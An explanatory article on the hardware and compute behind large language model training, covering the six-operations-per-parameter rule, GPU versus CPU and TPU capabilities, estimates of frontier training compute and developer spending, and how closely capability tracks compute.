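# Do large language models depend on GPUs, and can other training algorithms reduce their need for hardware?

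## What does training a language model ask of a chip?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a stretch of writing, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Chatbots and coding agents produce their output by choosing one token, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in tables. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions become good.

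Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, computer code and other text. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, partly through more prediction, on examples of good answers, and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes both stages for a recent model whose weights anyone may download. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 GPUs and over 100 million attempts. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with thousands of parallel arithmetic units, which engineers originally built for drawing images. GPUs are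 useful for training because of the kind of arithmetic it involves.

### One training step

Pre-training repeats a short procedure, often millions of times, and reinforcement learning uses much the same procedure once the model has generated its attempts.

Each training step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of text, say four million tokens, enters the model. Each token becomes a list of several thousand numbers, and the lists go through a stack of layers (Beam has 52), each of which multiplies them by its own tables of weights. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next tokens and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the model gave those tokens low probabilities.

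The backward pass then uses backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight should change. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. For every layer, it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in that layer's weights and in its inputs. The calculation for the preceding layer can't start until the result for the inputs is available. Once every weight has its gradient (the direction and strength of its effect on the loss), the weight update moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

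Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chips have to store them. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) calculate the memory this requires in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*. For a model of 64 layers and a batch of four million tokens, storing all the results would take about 84 terabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly a thousand Nvidia H100 GPUs. In practice, developers store a fraction of the results and recompute the rest.

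### Six operations per weight and token

Nearly all of the arithmetic in a training step is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) reports measurements on one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Matrix operations accounted for 99.80% of the FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions) but only 61% of the running time. Much of the remaining time was spent moving data to and from memory for operations that involve very little arithmetic.

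Because matrix multiplication dominates, a few lines of algebra give a good estimate of the total. Take a layer whose weight matrix W contains n weights. A token arrives as a list of numbers x, and the layer computes y = xW. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2n FLOP. Write L for the loss. The backward pass receives ∂L/∂y from the layer above and computes two products:

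- ∂L/∂W = xᵀ(∂L/∂y), the gradient for the weights
- ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)Wᵀ, the signal for the layer below

Each product again involves every weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes another 2n apiece. The layer therefore costs 6n FLOP per token, and adding up the layers and the tokens gives

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this rule, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same count to compare models. The backward pass does two-thirds of the arithmetic. The weight update adds very little because it happens once per batch. With four million tokens in a batch, the forward and backward passes take 24 million FLOP per weight, while the update takes a handful. The research group Epoch AI leaves the update out for this reason in *Estimating training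 compute of deep learning models*.

The rule counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their weights for any one token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model of the same size that used every weight for every token would have needed 21 times as much compute.

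Attention is the mechanism by which tokens in a text influence one another, and the rule ignores the part of it that compares tokens directly, without using weights. The computation these comparisons require grows with the length of the text. Austin and colleagues calculate that it exceeds the rest only when the text has more than eight times as many tokens as there are numbers in the list that represents each token, or around 64,000 tokens for a large model. The rule also omits the work of recomputing intermediate results to save memory. In the setup of *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), this added an extra forward pass, which raises the six operations to eight. The rule is close enough for ordinary pre-training, and most published estimates of training compute start from it or from the chip-time method described below.

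### Arithmetic, memory and links

A chip for training language models needs arithmetic speed above all. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That speed requires sparsity, in which the chip skips weights that equal zero. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the relevant figure is half as large, 989 trillion FLOP per second, according to Lockwood's notes on the chip.

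Memory matters as much as arithmetic speed, because the chip has to wait if numbers arrive too slowly. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read 3.35 terabytes from it per second. Dividing the arithmetic speed by the reading speed gives about 295 operations for each byte fetched, so the chip will sit idle unless it uses each number many times. Large matrix multiplications make this reuse possible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers (counting the result), so reuse grows with n. At two bytes per number, arithmetic becomes the limit once n passes roughly 900, and the matrices in large training runs are generally bigger than that.

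Unlike in training, a model generating text one token at a time multiplies its matrices by a single list of numbers, so it uses each weight once and then has to fetch the next from memory. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) classes training as mostly limited by arithmetic and generation as mostly limited by memory. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of generation, so memory bandwidth matters more in training too as developers use more reinforcement learning.

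Finally, the chip needs fast links to other chips. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which is more than one H100's memory can hold, even before counting gradients or intermediate results. Developers therefore spread the model and the batch over many chips, which must exchange partial results within each step. The H100's NVLink connection carries 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as its standard PCIe connection. Austin and colleagues point out that when the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, adding chips no longer speeds up training in proportion.

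A GPU supplies these things better than a CPU, the general-purpose processor at the centre of every computer. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to GPU programming attributes the difference to their design goals. A CPU runs a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as fast as possible, and devotes much of its silicon to caches and control, while a GPU runs thousands of slower sequences and devotes more of its silicon to arithmetic. A large matrix multiplication breaks up into millions of sums that do not depend on one another, so the GPU's slowness on any single sequence matters little. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* puts the GPU's advantage at about tenfold on a typical training workload.

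The CPU makers' own specifications suggest a somewhat smaller gap on paper. Intel rates its Xeon 6 server CPU, which has a small matrix unit in every core to reach this speed, at 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle per core, with up to 128 cores. At the base clock of 2.0 GHz that FPSBench lists for the 128-core version, this comes to 262 trillion FLOP per second, a little over a quarter of the H100's speed. But the H100 is no longer new, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a peak of 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's B300, nearly nine times the Xeon's figure. AMD (2026) claims a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second for its newest server CPU, about half the H100's.

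GPUs' main rivals also have matrix units. Chips built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks are called accelerators, and they include GPUs, Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The core of a TPU is a grid of multiply-and-add units, 256 by 256 in recent versions. Each unit passes its result directly to its neighbour, so the chip does not have to go back to memory in the middle of a matrix multiplication. The TPU also has fast memory and dedicated links to other TPUs. A modern GPU has similar parts. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* describes one as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. GPUs are still more flexible than TPUs, which would matter if neural networks changed in a way that a TPU's grid handles badly.

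### A worked example

No training run reaches a chip's peak speed. Utilisation, which engineers often call MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves on useful work:

utilisation = useful FLOP per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip).

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training infrastructure, applies this definition to both GPUs and TPUs. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for memory and for other chips, and because some work does not divide evenly. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% utilisation for a language model when no better estimate is available, and cites 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that tried to maximise utilisation. Reflection reports only 21% for Beam on B300s. A chip with low utilisation can still be fast if its peak is very high, so utilisation alone is a poor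 guide to which chip to use.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, and 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 396 trillion useful FLOP per second and would need about 500 years, though this is notional because the model would not fit on one chip. Ten thousand H100s at the same utilisation would need about 18 days. With batches of four million tokens, each step would last 0.42 seconds, during which the chips would have to combine gradients for all 70 billion weights. At Beam's 21% utilisation, the run would take five weeks.

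One 128-core Xeon 6 would need about 1,900 years at 40% utilisation, and ten thousand of them would need about 70 days. These times are probably too short, because they assume the same utilisation as for GPUs even though the CPUs have no link comparable to NVLink between them. Even so, ten thousand CPUs would finish in months.

Chips can be compared in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this unit to express how much compute each leading developer has. By peak BF16 performance, a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and the Xeon as about a quarter of one. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and links. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index that accounts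 for both when measuring capacity for inference, the running of finished models.

### Three kinds of dependence

People who say language models depend on GPUs may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The arithmetic gives no reason to think that training depends on GPUs as a particular type of chip. On Lockwood's figures, the H100's general-purpose units reach 134 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, about half the theoretical peak of the Xeon's matrix units. The H100 is fast at training because it has its own matrix units, which TPUs also have. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. A dependence on GPUs in particular would have to come from software, supply or habit. A frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) trained entirely on other chips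 would refute the claim that GPUs are necessary.

People who say that large language models depend on GPUs may mean parallel accelerators in general. That claim is much easier to defend, but the dependence is a matter of degree. Slower chips can perform the same multiplications, but they need more time, machines and electricity, and connecting them is harder. A new training algorithm would weaken this dependence if it avoided large matrix multiplications or needed far less traffic between chips.

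They may instead mean the total amount of compute. The example requires 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on any hardware, and only a change of method, model or data can reduce that number. If someone found a way to reach the same capability with a hundredth of the operations, a hundred H100s could finish in 18 days, the same time that ten thousand took with the old method. The developer would need far fewer chips but would still have good reason to buy accelerators, because a single Xeon would take 19 years.

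## How much compute do frontier models use?

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eighty times the worked example's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4–6), doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have risen more slowly, at about 3.5× a year, and cheaper chips account for most of the difference. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, so a fivefold increase in compute would raise costs about 3.4× (5 ÷ 1.49).

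### Estimating compute from outside

Most leading developers no longer publish the compute behind their models, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. When a developer discloses the number of parameters and tokens, the rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives a good estimate. Otherwise the next best evidence is the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation.

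Utilisation is usually the weak point. Epoch AI describes 30% to 50% as typical of large runs, but The Information reported about 11% at xAI's Colossus site, compared with 40% at rival laboratories, according to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*.

Estimates of Grok 4's training compute depend heavily on the utilisation assumed. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, based on what it knew about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours supply 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching the headline figure of 5 × 10²⁶ takes 57%, which would be unusually high for such a large run unless xAI did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. At 11%, the total would fall just short of 10²⁶. Nothing suggests that utilisation was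 that low, but the headline figure could easily be off by a third.

Developers sometimes disclose only the cost of training, and dividing it by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the chip-hours. If the cost is also undisclosed, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It uses each curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. Because newer methods achieve more with each FLOP, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which owe some of their performance to longer computation when they answer.

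Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true figure for one known model at a time. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was fairly close, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method overestimates compute for models that were trained unusually efficiently.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
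|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | chip-hours, scaled up from Grok 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | parameters × tokens |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | chips × time |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | benchmark scores |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | cost ÷ price of chip time |

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and graded its confidence in each estimate. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Low-confidence estimates can change a lot. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 was then 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with low confidence. A later table on the website *Power & grid demand*, drawn from Epoch AI's database, lists about 4 × 10²⁶, six times as much.

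Errors of this size greatly affect how two models rank but have little effect on the growth trend. If every recent estimate were too high by a factor of 2.2, the error would be spread over more than five years and change the yearly growth factor by about 15%.

Grok 4 is still at the top of the same table, followed by GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. GPT-5 is well below them, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But which run is the largest known depends as much on what companies disclose as on how much compute they use. Grok 4 is well over a year old, and the companies behind the strongest models of late 2026 have published little that outsiders could use to estimate training compute.

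### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from tokens to dollars

Open models allow a much firmer calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's current family of models, gives both inputs for the larger one, V4-Pro. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

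or about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴. Both figures cover pre-training only. DeepSeek afterwards trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, partly with reinforcement learning, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. The full training compute is therefore higher.

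To turn FLOP into money, Epoch AI divides by the useful work that one GPU does in an hour and multiplies by the hourly price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied this formula to Chinese models. They assumed the models were trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links but the same peak speed. For pre-training, they assumed utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. On the same assumptions, V4-Pro's pre-training would cost about $22 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. It would cost $12 million at 35% and $1.50, and $54 million at 15% and $3.00. These figures estimate the cost of renting H800s, not DeepSeek's actual bill, and 8-bit arithmetic would lower them.

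The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, from December 2024, gave the cost of training as $5.576 million, a figure that became widely known. This assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour for 2.788 million hours on H800 GPUs. The total covers pre-training, an extension to longer texts and a brief post-training stage.

The number of GPU-hours is plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the 2.664 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for pre-training, the chips had to average about 35% of their 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work.

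The fair comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the cost of another final training run, the run that produces the released model. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries and used an hourly rental price rather than the cost of buying a cluster. In January 2025 many commentators nonetheless made a misleading comparison with the entire budgets of American companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", in a remark that Epoch AI quotes. On that basis, DeepSeek's run cost perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much.

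### Most of the money goes on experiments

DeepSeek's figure left out its research budget, which it has not published, but there is evidence on research spending at three other companies. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for R&D, which allowed Denain and Wu to repeat the calculation for them.

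Denain and Wu used R&D compute spending of $141 million for MiniMax, from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Companies pay for a model's compute before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period to the models released one quarter later. They estimated the FLOP used in those models' final training runs and converted the total to dollars. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

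The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Companies spend so much beforehand because mistakes are expensive to discover during a large run. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, argued in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to know the algorithm is right before committing to a long run.

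The percentages are rough estimates, and they varied widely when Denain and Wu recalculated them 50,000 times with random values for utilisation and price. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, affects the results more than any other model. MiniMax discloses little about it, and its final run might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. At Denain and Wu's median estimate of $18 million, it accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's total drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This overcorrects, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the experiments for Hailuo in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing services from third parties but not research on hardware the company owns, so the true total is larger.

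A dollar spent on experiments also buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run, because engineers tune final runs to keep the chips busy, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%. They would remain a minority unless experiments were more than nine times less efficient, which is hard to believe. The conclusion is less secure for MiniMax, where the share is 22.6% and experiments would need to be only about three and a half times less efficient.

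If DeepSeek divided its spending in the same proportions, a final run of $5.6 million would imply an R&D compute budget between $25 million and $58 million. This is a guess based on three companies that differ a good deal from one another.

The size of a final training run is a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections cited by Epoch AI.

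### What the developers have and what they pay

The broadest measure is a developer's whole fleet, meaning all the chips it uses for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for the end of 2025. The H100-equivalents here compare chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
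|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure has the best evidence behind it because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity contained Nvidia's chips in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, and divides the power accordingly. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. If OpenAI had only Nvidia's newer GB200s, which do more work per watt, the same power would provide the computing capacity of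 2.3 million H100s. Epoch's estimate falls between these two rough figures, as expected for a mix of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s.

The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, and widens the uncertainty interval around its estimate.

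OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold in two years. In 2025, the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI still used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half.

In the prospectus it published in October 2026, before a planned share listing, Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. That is more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that this spending was four times as large in the second quarter as a year earlier.

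Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of the half-year's total on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* allows up to $640 million for free access to Claude and estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost, so the $5.93 billion does not isolate spending on R&D or on final training runs. If final runs took between 10% and 23% of that amount, as at the other three companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimate for Grok 4, although it would cover several models. Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of further capacity, by Tom's Hardware's count.

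The largest single site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire fleet a year earlier. Hardwareluxx's *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende* reports Musk's own count of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 of the newer GB300s. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if each chip counts as 2.5, Epoch AI's value for the GB200. Musk plans to add another 660,000 GB300s by the end of 2026, which would more than double the number of chips at the site.

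With this much capacity available, someone has probably already done a larger training run than Grok 4's, whether or not they have announced it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's, would occupy about 325,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If all of Colossus 2 could train one model at the efficiency that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, it would repeat Grok 4's training in a week and finish a run ten times as large in about ten weeks.

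## How closely does capability follow compute?

Based on Grok 4's estimated cost, a training run ten times as large would cost about $5 billion. Whether that would be worth it depends on how reliably models improve with training compute. Researchers can predict quite well how far extra compute will lower the loss, but they know much less about how far it will improve a model's abilities.

### From compute to loss

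The standard formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It then fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents set how fast they shrink. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21% and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 18%.

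Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can only add parameters by giving up tokens. The best split is the one where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Putting this back into the formula shows that the reducible loss, which is everything above E, is proportional to

compute^(−αβ/(α+β)) = compute^(−0.154).

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute. OpenAI's earlier scaling law did not separate out an irreducible part, and its exponent for the whole loss was only 0.050. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and explains that, under this law, accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much compute.

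Small differences in total loss can matter a lot. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7) give it a loss of about 1.94, and ten times the compute would lower that only to about 1.86. DeepMind's older model Gopher used the same compute as Chinchilla, with four times the parameters and a quarter of the data. The formula gives Gopher a loss only about 0.05 higher, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

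The constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that the Chinchilla paper had rounded the results too coarsely. The printed constants imply that the best model for Chinchilla's budget would have seen about 90 tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other methods pointed to about 20. The corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, bring the three methods into agreement. With the corrected fit, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, slightly more than with the printed constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices about training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different results.

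Developers now often deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 per active parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, points out that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Because the ratio varies so much, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much compute was used to train a model.

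### From loss to capability

Capability also rises with compute, but much less regularly. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. But there are large exceptions. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 45% a year later with little more than a third of the compute.

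A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

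score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ten points should mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say in general what ten points let a model do. Developers can also inflate their scores by training for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more.

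The index is calculated without training compute, so it is a fair test of how much compute improves capability. Ho and colleagues measured this within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each generation have similar data and methods. On average, ten times the compute added the equivalent of about 9 ECI points, with a range of about 7 to 11. The gains vary more in Epoch AI's scores from August 2026. Llama 2 70B used ten times the compute of Llama 2 7B and scored 15 points higher, while in the Llama 3.1 generation about fifty times the compute added only 14 points.

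### Comparing developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the effect of compute across the whole industry in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked whether leading developers owe their position to compute or to methods that their rivals lack. Their regression relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer, and treats the variation left over as specific to the model.

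Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, while a model's developer explained at least 14%. Even within one company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th to reach the same score.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. By their estimates, the growth in compute between the two models was more than enough to explain the whole improvement.

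That result relies on a figure for GPT-4.5 that is almost certainly too high. Mertens and colleagues took the figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is ten times the later figure in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, even the top of both ranges gives less than 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute would explain about 85% of the improvement since Llama 2 70B instead of more than 100%. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without any of the LifeArchitect.ai figures and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

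Their appendix suggests that extra compute may help less in very large runs. When they split the major developers' models into two halves by compute, the benefit of a tenfold increase was less than half as large among the models trained with more compute. Each half has only 61 models, so the difference may partly reflect which models happened to be in each.

None of these correlations can show how much compute would achieve by itself. The companies with the most compute also tend to have the best data and the most experienced researchers, and later models benefit from both more compute and better methods. Mertens and colleagues adjust for the developer and the period, but a company may still save its best data and best-tested methods for its largest run. Epoch AI also estimates some of the compute figures from benchmark scores, so using them to predict benchmark scores is partly circular.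 The best evidence that compute itself lowers the loss comes from experiments like DeepMind's, in which the same team varied the size of the model and the amount of data. The closest equivalent for capability is a comparison within one generation of models, such as the Llamas.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also hide compute. Google used it to make Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The small model then looks very efficient because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

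### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the link between compute and capability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to estimates in Epoch AI's database, GPT-5 used about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-4.5, yet it scores 150 on the ECI, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. Even if the gap in compute were much smaller, more compute could not explain the improvement.

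Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Tripling the small amount of post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling the far larger amount of pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, using them for $2 million of post-training reduces the pre-training needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million.

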